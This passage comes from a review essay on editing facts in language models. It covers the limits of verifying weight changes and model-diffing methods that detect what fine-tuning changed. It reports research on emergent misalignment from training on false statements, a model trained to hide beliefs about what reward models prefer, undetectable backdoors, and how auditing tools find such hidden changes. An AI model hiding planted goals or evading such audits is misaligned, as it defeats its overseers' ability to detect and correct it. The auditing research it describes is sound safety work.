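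This weakens the claim that an editor has found the stored fact and replaced it. An edit can succeed by adding a signal strong enough to outweigh what the model would otherwise recall. Cao and colleagues compared models before and after successful edits and found that attention in the middle and late layers contributed most to promoting the new answer, while attention and feed-forward blocks together suppressed the old one. Producing the new answer therefore involves much more of the model than the matrix that ROME edits.

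### From the benchmark to ordinary use

A high efficacy score can also overstate how well an edit worked. On CounterFact, an edit passes if the new answer is more probable than the old one, even if the model would write something else. The new answers are also unusually short. Park and Jo found that 98% of them are a single token for Llama 3, compared with 16% in KAMEL, another collection of facts. Edits failed more often when the answers were longer, especially in the models that fill in masked words.

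Cao and colleagues included two tests whose prompts cast doubt on the edited fact, as a user might. ROME's edits to Llama 2 succeeded every time on the original prompts, but held up in only 3% of cases on one test and 41% on the other. A user who expressed some doubt could therefore have brought back the old answer.

*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) obtained nearly the same efficacy, generalization and specificity scores as the original paper after 2,000 edits. But the edited models often wrote incoherent text, which these three standard scores did not reflect. Suresh and Hariharan found a likely fault in the original text-generation code, and avoiding it improved the text from the unedited models but not from the edited ones. They couldn't establish whether the remaining incoherence came from another software fault or from the edits.

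### Damage after thousands of edits

A company that corrected errors as users reported them would edit the same model repeatedly. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) tested this by making up to 2,000 edits to GPT-J, one at a time. With both ROME and MEMIT, specificity declined steadily and the model forgot some of the earlier edits. It forgot about a third as many with MEMIT as with ROME.

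Suresh and Hariharan pushed AlphaEdit further, to 10,000 edits. The table gives its efficacy on CounterFact, in percent:

| Edits made | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 99.5 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 97.5 |
| 5,000 | 49.2 | 48.3 | 49.0 | 48.2 |
| 10,000 | 48.5 | 97.8 | 69.4 | 47.5 |

Efficacy compares two answers, so a score near 50% is about what random guessing would give. But the figures for 5,000 edits are suspicious, because four different models scored within a point of each other and GPT-J then recovered almost completely after 5,000 more edits. It's hard to see how further editing could have repaired it, and Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is real.

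Their results on other tests are easier to believe, because the decline is gradual or lasting. Llama 3 8B's score on the academic test MMLU fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 over the 10,000 edits. Its score on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about a passage, fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1. Although none of the edits were about refusals, the model also got worse at telling dangerous requests, which it should refuse, from harmless ones that only sound dangerous.

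AlphaEdit also failed outright on two newer models, Phi-3 and Gemma 2. Gemma 2 rescales the output of each feed-forward block before passing it on, which probably breaks the method's assumption that a change to W carries through unchanged. The evidence for Phi-3 is weaker because the model scored close to chance on CounterFact even before editing.

### Predicting and reducing the side effects

If side effects are unavoidable, it would help to predict where they will occur. *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simple predictor called CLARE, which measures how similar the model's activations for two facts are at one middle layer. The more similar the activations, the more an edit to one fact should disturb the other, as Kaplan and colleagues found with fine-tuning.

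The researchers tested CLARE with five editing methods on three models, using 1,000 pairs of an edited fact and a fact that should have stayed the same. The rank correlation between predicted and actual disturbance ranged from 0.70 to 0.92, where 1 is a perfect ranking. An earlier method that compares gradients scored 0.31 to 0.69. The researchers chose pairs that covered a wide range of disturbance, which tends to raise correlations, so CLARE may rank ordinary pairs less well. It also predicts how far the model's probabilities will move, not whether an answer will become wrong. Even so, a tester who can check only 500 of 10,000 facts would do better to start with those that CLARE ranks highest than to pick facts at random.

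Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the side effects in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*. They first measured the problem in GPT-J. Averaged over five editing methods, the edits changed 62.5% of the related facts that should have changed, but also 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same.

One editing method, JNO, first lists the related facts that should change with each edit and the facts that shouldn't. It plans new values for everything on the first list together and limits the changes most likely to affect the second. If the plan still looks likely to fail, JNO skips the edit, which happened with 3.7% of requests in a test on Llama 3 8B. In that test, JNO scored 72.1% on logical generalization, compared with 63.1% for the best earlier method, and 72.4% on relation specificity, compared with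 58.7%. Its efficacy was about three points below the best score. When JNO had to make every edit, it kept most of its gain in relation specificity but only about a third of its gain in logical generalization.

These scores are much higher than AlphaEdit's 21% for logical generalization in *SUIT*, but the tests differ. Huang and colleagues also gave every method the related facts to edit, so a method could score well by writing those facts in directly. That is a reasonable way to update a model, but it isn't evidence that the model works out the consequences of an edit by itself. It also requires someone to decide which related facts to include with each edit.

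### Which other beliefs should change?

That decision is harder than it looks. Consider four statements about Prince's new sibling:

- Carminowe is Prince's sibling.
- Siblings have at least one parent in common.
- Prince's parents are the people the model named before the edit.
- Carminowe's parents are the people the model named before the edit, and neither is a parent of Prince.

They can't all be true, so anyone who accepts the first has to give up at least one of the others, and logic alone doesn't determine which. Perhaps Carminowe has different parents from the ones on record, or Prince does, or the two became siblings by adoption. RippleEdits requires Prince's mother to stay the same, which is sensible but doesn't follow from the new fact.

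Philosophers call this the problem of belief revision: how a rational person should change her other beliefs when she learns something new. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024), Hase and colleagues argue that research on editing has taken on this problem without solving it, and so rests on "shaky theoretical ground". They list twelve open problems. Some concern the goal of being able to make any edit, since some edits have many unknown consequences. Others concern the tests. Earlier researchers had edited claims such as "half of Americans are living paycheck to paycheck", which is too imprecise for anyone to work out what follows from it. A third group concerns whether a language model has beliefs to edit. A model that gives different answers to different wordings of a question may have no single belief for an edit to replace.

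The difficulty is less serious for real corrections than for invented facts. When a developer corrects Australia's capital from "Sydney" to "Canberra", an evaluator can look up what else should change. If the model also places Australia's parliament in Sydney, that answer should change too. CounterFact and much of RippleEdits use invented facts, partly to ensure the model doesn't already know the new answer. An editing method may therefore handle real corrections better than poor scores on these benchmarks suggest.

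Even when an edited fact is true, people can disagree about what follows from it. Cohen and colleagues give the example of the footballer Lionel Messi joining Inter Miami. His league changes with his team. His country of residence probably changes too, but he could live elsewhere, so until somebody reports where he lives, an evaluator who marks the old answer wrong is guessing. The edit alone doesn't determine how confident the model should be that he has moved.

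### Where editing works

Several editing methods can reliably make a suitable model give a new short answer to a question and its rewordings, without a full training run. The independent replication of AlphaEdit confirmed this for 2,000 edits on three models. The method also worked well on a newer model, Qwen 2.5 3B, where efficacy reached 99.8% and specificity fell only from 84.0% to 80.0%.

An edit is also easier to document than fine-tuning. A ROME edit consists of one column and one row of numbers, which a developer can save with a date and a reason. As with an adapter, subtracting the product of the column and row from W undoes the change. Someone who receives an edited model without this record may still be able to detect the change. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how the rank-one form of a ROME edit can be used to find the edited layer, and how the edited matrix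 can be used to identify the relation, such as "capital of".

This makes editing a plausible choice for a developer who needs to correct a few simple facts and can test each correction, its consequences, and the answers that CLARE ranks as most at risk. Editing is also useful for research. Meng and colleagues designed ROME to study how models store facts, not as a practical way to update them on a large scale. They observed that a model with a successfully edited fact will still guess at others, and advised against relying on language models for facts in critical settings.

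## The argument that weight changes are hard to verify

A developer who has corrected a model's answer about Australia's capital can confirm in seconds that it now answers "Canberra". Verification takes more than that. It means obtaining evidence that the change did what she intended and nothing else that matters. The argument that this is hard has four premises:

1. A single weight has no readable meaning, so she can't find out what changed by reading the new weights.
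2. An update isn't confined to its target, so she has to check more than the target.
3. Tests cover only a tiny share of the inputs the model might receive.
4. Mathematical proofs that cover every input don't reach models of this size.

The conclusion that weight-only changes are hard to verify holds only if there are just three ways to check them: reading the weights, testing and proof. Comparing a model's activations before and after a change may be a fourth.

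### Why a single weight is unreadable

A weight sets how strongly one neuron, meaning one of the numbers a layer computes, affects another. Neurons rarely stand for a single thing, such as Australia or Canberra, so an engineer usually can't read the weight between two of them like a row in a database. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a neuron that might respond to city names, date formats, programming tokens and proper names, depending on the context. Changing a weight attached to that neuron could affect answers about any of them.

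A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has neurons by letting features share neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied the effect in small networks trained on artificial data, including one that had only two numbers to represent five features.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates the idea with colours. Suppose a layer with two neurons represents red as (1, 0) and blue as (0, 1). It can then represent purple as (1, 1), so two neurons represent three colours. Each neuron is active for two of the colours, so its activity alone doesn't reveal which one is present. The drawback is interference, because the layer can't distinguish a purple object from a red one beside a blue one. This matters little if red and blue objects seldom appear together. Most facts also seldom appear together, since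 few passages mention Canberra, Prince and *Varghese* at once.

The largest GPT-2 passes 1,600 numbers per token from one layer to the next, but its training text covered far more than 1,600 subjects. If each subject had its own neuron, the model would soon run out of neurons, which is a reason to expect large models to use the same neuron for several subjects.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that superposition isn't the only possible reason a neuron has several meanings. In a layer with two neurons, two features could lie along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Each neuron would then respond to both features, even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

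The premise holds under either explanation, because in both cases the meaning lies in combinations of neurons. But the premise concerns only single weights, and sparse autoencoders can find combinations with much clearer meanings. An engineer who makes a ROME edit also knows which key and value she inserted, even if she can't interpret the matrix she inserted them into.

### How far an update spreads

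The spread of an update is easiest to calculate for a single linear layer, which computes y = Wx. Suppose a developer takes one training step on an input a. Let η be the step size and g the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The update rule gives:

new W = W − η g aᵀ

For any other input b, the output then changes by:

(new W) b − W b = −η g (a · b)

Here a · b is the overlap of the two inputs, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The output for a itself changes by −η g (a · a). Dividing one change by the other gives:

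change for b / change for a = (a · b) / (a · a)

If a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8), both vectors have length 1, a · a is 1, and a · b is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. The output for b therefore moves 60% as far as the output for a. A step that raises Canberra's score by 0.5 after the first prompt also raises it by 0.3 after the second, even if Canberra is the wrong answer there.

The second output stays the same only if the two inputs are at right angles. Lists of 1,600 numbers can point in at most 1,600 directions that are all at right angles to each other. A model in superposition represents more features than that, so some must overlap, although many overlaps may be small.

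The ratio is exact only for one linear layer, but Kaplan and colleagues found that damage in whole models also grew with the similarity of the activations. Editing methods such as AlphaEdit remove most of the overlap for the facts they sample. Spillover can be zero if two skills use separate parts of a network. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha, 2026) proves this for networks with one hidden layer, provided the neurons an edit changes don't feed into the output for the other skill. The premise therefore holds because of how language models share weights between skills, and a different design might avoid it.

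Someone who used this calculation to decide what to check would look at the answers to similar questions, such as those about other capitals or other Australian cities, and would miss some of the most serious side effects.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues showed that fine-tuning a model on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code, can make it broadly misaligned, even on questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reproduced it in Llama 3.3 70B with data about risky financial decisions. The rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%.

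*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect varies a lot between test questions. It also reports that fine-tuning shifted the model's activations in similar directions for the training prompts and the test prompts. The model's internal representations of questions on unrelated subjects can therefore be more similar than a tester would guess from the wording.

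Someone correcting a model's facts wouldn't train it on insecure code or reckless financial advice. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from November, investigates whether harmless but false statements can have the same effect.

### Training a model on answers it disbelieves

Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, wrote wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports, then rewrote each answer three times to make it worse. A second model rated how wrong the answers were, and the researchers sorted them into five levels. In an example from a smaller Qwen model, the mildest wrong answer put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and the worst had it floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

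The researchers used adapters to fine-tune a copy of the model on each level of error, and other copies on correct answers. They then asked all the copies unrelated questions designed to reveal misalignment. The copy trained on the mildest mathematics errors gave misaligned answers 4% of the time, and the copy trained on the worst did so over 60% of the time. The copies lost little of their general ability.

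Villegas-Suarez and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between the training answers and what the model "believes". They measured belief from the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions and with a linear probe for truth. In all four subjects, the less the original model "believed" the training answers, the more misaligned it became. After training, it gave wrong answers when writing freely but still favoured the right ones on multiple-choice questions.

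This part of the study can't separate the effect of the model's disbelief from the effect of the answers' absurdity, because the answers the model believed least were also the most nonsensical. A model that learns to write nonsense about arithmetic may also write nonsense in other conversations.

A second experiment came closer to ordinary fact correction by changing one fact at a time. The researchers started with 20 facts and kept the 12 that the original model clearly represented as true. They included the result of the Brexit referendum and Jon Fosse's Nobel Prize. For each fact, the researchers prepared training answers to 120 questions in three versions:

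- True: the answers state the real outcome.
- Instructed-false: the model wrote the answers after being told to get the topic wrong, for example by claiming that Remain won the referendum, and never to acknowledge the falsehood.
- Immersive-false: the model wrote the answers after reading a description of a world in which Remain won, and an assurance that it knew this to be true.

The researchers removed these instructions before training, so the model saw only the questions and the answers. They then used a probe to measure how much of the original belief survived:

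surviving belief = (average score of true statements − average score of false ones) / spread of scores on unrelated prompts

All the models trained on instructed-false answers stated the false fact, but they differed in how strongly they still represented the true one. The more of the original belief survived, the more misaligned the model became. The correlation was 0.96 on Betley's questions and 0.77 on a set based on work at the UK's AI Security Institute. The 0.96 figure excludes Pluto, where the model was more misaligned than its surviving belief would predict. With only a dozen facts, that exclusion may overstate the relationship.

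The immersive version of each falsehood produced less misalignment than the other version for all 12 facts on Betley's questions and for 11 of the 12 on the other set. For some facts, including Fosse's prize, there was almost no difference. With the immersive version, most models came to represent the false fact as true, so what they stated conflicted less with what they represented.

Could a developer have spotted the more dangerous data before training? Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tried several screening methods on seven of the facts:

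| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard, a safety filter | Flagged at most 2.25% of any false-fact dataset |
| GPT-4o, scoring harm | Flagged at most 1.25% |
| Word-counting classifier | Separated the two versions with 89% accuracy, but only 60% on a fact it hadn't seen |
| Persona vectors, which are directions in the activations linked to traits such as dishonesty | Detected falsehood, but scored the two versions similarly on most traits |

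The two content filters worked on openly harmful medical and financial advice, flagging 76–99% of it. The persona vectors did show one consistent difference, which isn't mentioned in the paper's abstract. The instructed-false data scored higher on all seven facts for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The researchers suspect this is because of the instruction never to qualify the claim. If so, sycophancy scores wouldn't help screen data written without that instruction.

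The study is good evidence that training on one fact can affect behaviour far from that fact, but much weaker evidence that ordinary corrections are dangerous. The data was deliberately false, and training on the true versions didn't raise misalignment above its usual level. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues argue that a true update resembles a falsehood when it contradicts what the model learned earlier. But they excluded events from after the model's training, which many real updates concern. In other cases, as with knowledge editing, the model may have learned no firm answer for the update to contradict. The experiments used only adapters and only Qwen and Gemma models, and other researchers have yet to replicate them.

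The misalignment was also broad enough for standard tests to catch after training. A developer would probably have noticed it by running a general test of behaviour, but not by testing only whether the model stated the new fact.

### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose a developer runs 3,000 independent trials of a corrected model and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were p, the probability of this result would be:

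(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

For p = 0.1%, that is about 5%. So at 95% confidence, she can rule out failure rates above about 0.1%, but not a rate of 0.1%, which would produce about 1,000 failures over a million uses. As a rule of thumb, n clean trials are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3/n, so ruling out rates above one in a million takes about three million clean trials.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Testing 3,000 rewordings of the question about Australia's capital provides much less information than testing 3,000 unrelated questions. A test in English with no failures also gives no statistical guarantee for Turkish, or for users who are trying to make the model fail.

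Testing every input is impossible in practice. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that, to be certain a property always holds, a tester who sees only inputs and outputs needs, in the worst case, a number of queries proportional to the number of possible inputs.

Uddin and colleagues show how tests can miss a failure that occurs only between the tested inputs. They study edits meant to remove a skill from a network, such as detecting that one quantity exceeds another. For any finite set of test inputs, they construct an edited network in which the skill is absent at every test point but remains in a narrow gap between two of them. In one example, the skill was absent at all 40,401 evenly spaced test points and 300 random ones, but was still active in a band 0.0006 wide between neighbouring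 test points 0.002 apart.

The researchers also saw this happen without arranging it. Of 160 small networks with four or five inputs, trained in the ordinary way, three passed all the tests after an edit but still had the skill on some inputs. The researchers then tried two million random inputs and did not find it. By the 3/n rule, the skill survived in less than about 1.5 millionths of the input space.

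A gap that small rarely matters when inputs are random, but it matters when people search for it, as they do when trying to get around a model's safety training. The theorem also covers only deterministic tests, in which the same answers always lead to the same next question and verdict. Random sampling can still bound how often failures occur, which is often what a developer needs to know. However, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a model can be changed in ways that no efficient test can detect.

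### How far proofs reach

Formal verification tries to prove that a network's output has some property for every input in a chosen set. For example, a proof might show that an image classifier still recognises a stop sign when each pixel changes by up to 1%. After such a proof, no test within those limits can find an exception.

The usual method follows a range of possible values through the network instead of a single input. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives an example of why this gets difficult. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, which both lie between −2 and 2. The next layer adds these results. The sum is 2x₁, so it must lie between −2 and 2, but a method that doesn't track how the two results are related can only show that it lies between −4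 and 4.

Such overestimates build up from layer to layer. They never lead to a false proof, but the final range may be too wide to prove anything. More careful methods split the inputs into smaller regions and check each one. In the worst case, the time this takes grows exponentially with the network's size.

The number of layers is an obstacle to verification, as well as the number of weights. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculated output ranges for a network with about a billion weights, but it had only one hidden layer. When they used a cruder method for part of the calculation, the ranges were off by about 5 in a four-layer network and by more than 700 in a six-layer one. Language models have dozens of layers, and attention steps that are harder to analyse.

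The annual competition for neural network verification tools gives an idea of the current limits. The largest network in the 2026 edition had 138 million parameters, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. It was an image classifier, less than a thousandth the size of GPT-3. The competition's image-classifying transformers, which are closer in design to language models, had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Their designers deliberately kept them small, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The tools were given networks of these sizes to verify, but a tool may still fail to find a proof.

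Some researchers have worked with real language models, but on much narrower questions:

- *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) checked whether the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 would keep the same most probable next token under tiny changes to its input. At the largest change reported, it certified 40% of 50 samples. The method depends on a safety multiplier. With a multiplier of 1.5, an attack overturned two certified results, so the researchers raised it to 2.
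- *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) verified how a system of GPT-2's size closes quotation marks. The verified part was a replacement that the researchers had built, not the mechanism the original model had learned.
- Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, studied models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, one prompt at a time.

BEAVER explores a model's possible responses in order of probability and checks each complete one. Suppose it has found correct answers with a total probability of 70% and wrong ones with a total of 10%. The chance of a correct answer must lie between 70% and 90%, because the responses that make up the remaining 20% haven't been checked. This is a guarantee about a large model, and a developer could use it to check the answer to "What is the capital of Australia?", but it covers only that exact wording. To draw conclusions about many prompts, Wadhwa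 and colleagues still rely on sampling them.

Uddin and colleagues come closest to what a developer would want, because they prove that an edit removes one skill and preserves another. Their exact method worked on a transformer 8 numbers wide that read six tokens, but it ran out of time on one 16 wide with two attention heads and eight tokens. A looser method handled a transformer 64 wide with two layers. The largest GPT-2 is 1,600 wide with 48 layers. Even with the looser method, the proof covered only small disturbances to the numbers that represent the input, and replacing a single token moves those numbers at least 324 times as far as those disturbances do.

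A proof needs an exact statement of what to prove, which faster computers wouldn't provide. These experiments involved skills that can be defined exactly, such as telling whether a text contains more opening than closing quotation marks. But nobody has an exact definition of a misleading answer, or a complete list of what matters when a developer corrects a fact.

### Medicines, people and small updates

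One objection is that the argument demands too much. Regulators approve medicines after trials on a limited number of patients and certify aircraft without testing every possible flight. On this view, statistical evidence should also be enough to verify a chatbot's answers about geography.

This is a strong reply to anyone who equates verification with proof. Developers even have some advantages over medical researchers. They can give the old and new models the same questions, while a patient can't both take a drug and not take it. Developers can also run thousands of trials in an afternoon and restore the old model if something goes wrong.

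Tests provide weaker evidence about untested situations for language models than for aircraft or medicines. Aircraft engineers know enough physics to predict what happens between two tested loads, but nobody has a comparable theory for predicting what a language model will do between two tested prompts. A medicine also keeps the same formula after approval, while developers may update a model every few weeks, and each update weakens the evidence from earlier tests.

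Employers hire lawyers without inspecting their neurons, relying instead on exams, references and experience, so unreadable weights alone don't make a system untrustworthy. But exams work partly because people resemble each other. An examiner can assume that learning about a new ruling won't make a lawyer dishonest about cooking. *Knowingly Wrong* gives a reason not to assume the same of models. A popular model can also repeat the same mistake to millions of users, far more people than one lawyer could advise.

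The most promising objection is that small updates may be easier to verify than whole models. A developer knows which weights she changed. With a ROME edit, she can calculate how far the edited layer's output moves for any input, and she can use CLARE to help her choose which other facts to test first. Uddin and colleagues have proved that some edits to very small networks leave another skill intact.

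For large models, though, a small change to the weights or the training data doesn't guarantee a small change in behaviour. The single-fact experiments in *Knowingly Wrong* trained adapters on answers to only 120 questions, yet some of the resulting models gave misaligned answers on unrelated subjects. Later layers can also amplify a small shift in an earlier one. An edit that affects very little may fail too, because it leaves related answers unchanged.

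### How strong "hard to verify" can be

How hard verification is depends on what the developer wants to establish. Suppose she has corrected a model that used to name Sydney as Australia's capital:

| Claim | What it would take | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|
| The model usually answers "Canberra" | A few hundred varied questions | Yes |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 ordinary questions now get a worse answer | About 3,000 independent questions with no new errors | Yes, if the questions resemble real use |
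| Fewer than 1 in a million do | About three million, and a nearly perfect way to grade them | Rarely |
| No input produces a harmful side effect | A proof, and an exact definition of harm | No |

Grading becomes the main problem in the third row. An automatic judge that wrongly marks one answer in 1,000 would report about 3,000 errors that aren't there, and it could miss real ones.

Each premise is broadly true of current models, but together they support only the conclusion that a weight change can't be fully verified. A developer can obtain good evidence that a correction worked and that common side effects are rare, but she can't rule out rare failures, failures on kinds of input she didn't test, or failures that someone finds by deliberately searching. This remaining risk may be acceptable for a quiz app, but not for a system that gives drug doses to millions of people.

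The same limits apply to the model before the correction, which nobody had proved safe either. But after the correction, the developer can no longer rely on some of the evidence she had gathered about the old version, including any months of uneventful use.

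## Looking inside the model to see what changed

Besides reading the weights, testing and proof, developers can check a weight change with model diffing, which compares a model before and after training to find out what changed. This is the best reply to the premise that weights are unreadable, because a difference between two models can have a clear meaning even if no single weight does. Testers also don't have to guess in advance where a side effect will appear.

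Researchers can compare two models at four levels:

- Weights: the difference is a complete record of the change, but nobody can read it directly.
- Activations: running both models on the same text can reveal a change that hasn't affected what the new model writes.
- Output probabilities: comparing the scores for every possible next token can show that a word has become more likely, even if the model still picks a different one.
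- Finished answers: comparing these requires no access to the inside of either model, but it misses anything that doesn't show up in the text.

Researchers test a method on models with a known, planted change. A few kinds of change appear in most of the studies. Some models learned false facts from invented documents, for example that professional bakers use frozen butter and bake cakes at 450°F. Others learned to give harmful advice on one subject, which also causes emergent misalignment. A third group learned to give hints about a secret word without revealing it, and one model, trained on lists of numbers that never mention animals, learned to prefer cats.

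### Activation differences on unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for traces of the training in text that had nothing to do with it:

1. Run 10,000 samples of ordinary web text through the old and new models, and record the middle layer's activations for the first five tokens.
2. At each of the five positions, subtract the old activations from the new ones and average the result over all the samples.
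3. Translate each average difference into tokens, for example by applying the model's own final step, which normally turns activations into token scores.
4. Steer the new model, which means adding a multiple of the average difference to its activations while it writes.

Averaging removes most of what is specific to any one passage and keeps what the training added across all passages. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments". When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered model recommended high-growth stocks.

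The researchers gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also question both models, and asked it to work out what the training had been about. Another model graded its answers from 1 to 5. The test covered 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, 20 of which had learned false facts. Compared with agents that could only question the models, this agent was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the training and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. If the second figure compares success rates, the other agents got the details right at most about 3% of the time.

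The agent didn't always identify the details either. For one model trained on false claims about cakes, it correctly reported that the training covered technical cooking instructions but didn't say which claims were false, and it received a score of 3.

The trace this method relies on is itself a form of spillover, since the model's activations shift towards baking even when the text is about something else. When the researchers removed the average difference, the models did worse on their training data but better on unrelated text. They suspect the models overfit because every training document was about the same subject, so a constant bias towards it always lowered the loss. Fine-tuning a model only on questions about Australia's capital might leave a similar trace, and finding it would be a good reason to retrain with more varied data.

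### Words that became more likely

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares token scores instead of activations. The recommended settings use the first 30 tokens of 1,000 web texts, which gives 30,000 positions. At each position, a program subtracts the old model's score for every token from the new model's score and lists the 100 tokens that gained most. It then counts how often each token appears across the 30,000 lists.

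The method can detect a word that became slightly more likely at many positions but never likely enough for the model to write it. For one model with false beliefs about cakes, "Technique" appeared in 20.1% of the lists and "Frozen" in 9.6%. For a model that hid the word "smile", related words such as "selfies" appeared in about half of the lists.

Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with the activation method on a small Qwen model trained on the cake documents. They added increasing amounts of ordinary web text to the training data, up to twice as much as the cake text, which makes the change harder to find. Diff Mining produced more relevant tokens at every level of mixing, and an agent given those tokens also scored higher. Minder and Dumas worked on both methods, so the researchers weren't comparing their own method with a weak version of a rival's.

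A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI scoring models reward, and then to hide them. In an earlier exercise with such a model, some teams of auditors failed to work out what it was hiding even after tens of hours. A single run of Diff Mining produced tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. One of the top ten tokens was "chocolate", which matches the belief that recipes score higher when they include chocolate, even where it doesn't belong.

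The one-third figure may overstate what an auditor would learn. Kocher and colleagues matched tokens to beliefs they already knew, and some matches are loose, such as "math" for a belief about reassuring users that maths is hard. An auditor who saw "chocolate" would know to ask about chocolate, but wouldn't know that the model would recommend adding it to unsuitable dishes. It would also help to know how many of the beliefs a list of random nouns would match.

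The method's findings depend on the text used. The researchers found a belief about colour words in Spanish answers only when they used Spanish or multilingual text, and they found one about probabilities when they used mathematics problems. An auditor using only English web pages would have missed both.

### Features that belong mostly to one model

A sparse autoencoder breaks one model's activations into features. A crosscoder, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2024, does this for two models at once. It describes both models' activations with a single list of feature strengths, z, but gives each feature one direction in the old model and another in the new:

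old activations ≈ W_old z

new activations ≈ W_new z

The length of a direction shows how much the feature contributes to that model's activations. To find features that belong mostly to the new model, researchers calculate:

relative length = length in new model / (length in old model + length in new model)

A feature that both models use equally scores 0.5. A feature with a length of 3 in the new model and 1 in the old scores 0.75, so it is a good candidate for a feature that training added or strengthened.

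Ordinary crosscoders tend to miss small changes. Their training rewards accurate reconstruction of the activations, and a change that affects only a few passages hardly alters the total error. *Delta-Crosscoder* is a version designed to correct this. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserve 80% of the features for differences between the models and add a second loss:

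difference loss = ‖(new activations − old activations) − (W_new − W_old) z‖²

Only the reserved features count in this loss, so the crosscoder has to use them to explain how the two models differ. The researchers also had each model answer 100,000 prompts and ran all the answers through both models. The effects of the training are more visible in these answers.

They tried Delta-Crosscoder on ten models with up to 9 billion parameters. For each model, they took the three reserved features with the highest relative length, steered the model with them, and looked at the texts that activated them most. They counted a success if at least one feature both affected the planted behaviour and responded to text about it. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded with all ten models. An earlier crosscoder that also reserves features succeeded with six. A plain crosscoder succeeded with four or five, depending on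 its settings and on which of the paper's two inconsistent counts is right.

Among these studies, the steering results come closest to checking a factual change. Kassem and colleagues asked the original model, which had not been trained on the cake documents, whether professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. It correctly said they don't. When they added the cake feature to its activations, it said they do. This shows that the feature can cause the model to make the false claim, which is stronger evidence than a list of words about baking.

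In the models trained on harmful advice, the crosscoder also separated two effects of the training. One feature controlled the harmful advice, and another controlled refusals. Strengthening the refusal feature made both the old and the new model refuse even harmless requests, while weakening it made them comply with dangerous ones. A developer could therefore learn that the training had affected refusals as well as the advice it targeted.

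The evidence on false alarms is weaker. The paper reports a false-positive rate of 0%, but it counts a false positive whenever a method fails to find the planted change, which is a miss. A better test applied the method to two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The relative length of every reserved feature fell between 0.492 and 0.506, so no feature stood out. But identical models produce identical activations for the same text, so there were no differences that could have caused a false alarm. A harder test would compare a model with a copy that had received some harmless general training.

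### Putting the change into words

A list of tokens or a set of example texts still needs interpreting. Two recent projects train language models to describe the change directly.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, October 2026) used a tool with two parts. The first part turns a list of activations into a short description, and the second tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. Training rewards both parts when the rebuilt list matches the original. The study gave the first part the difference between two models' activations instead of one model's activations.

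The tool had learned only from single models, so the researchers first tested whether it could handle arithmetic on activations. They used analogies such as "king − man + woman", where the answer should be "queen". The tool's descriptions included the right answer 80–87% of the time and almost never included the subtracted word.

They then tested 20 secret words on each of four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For most of the test models, at least one of four descriptions of the same difference contained the secret word. This often worked on tokens before the user's question, so the model didn't have to write anything. But a description counted as a hit if the word appeared anywhere in it. An auditor who didn't know the word would have many descriptions to read, each containing other plausible nouns. The word "book", and to a lesser extent "song", also appeared in descriptions for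 nearly every model, regardless of its secret word. Comparing the descriptions for several retrained models makes such false alarms easier to spot.

Further training on activation differences helped in one case. For secret words that the tool hadn't seen in training, the share of descriptions naming the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen 2.5 7B, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma 3 12B.

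The researchers also compared four methods on Qwen models trained to give harmful advice. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The scores are averages on the same 1-to-5 scale that Minder and colleagues used:

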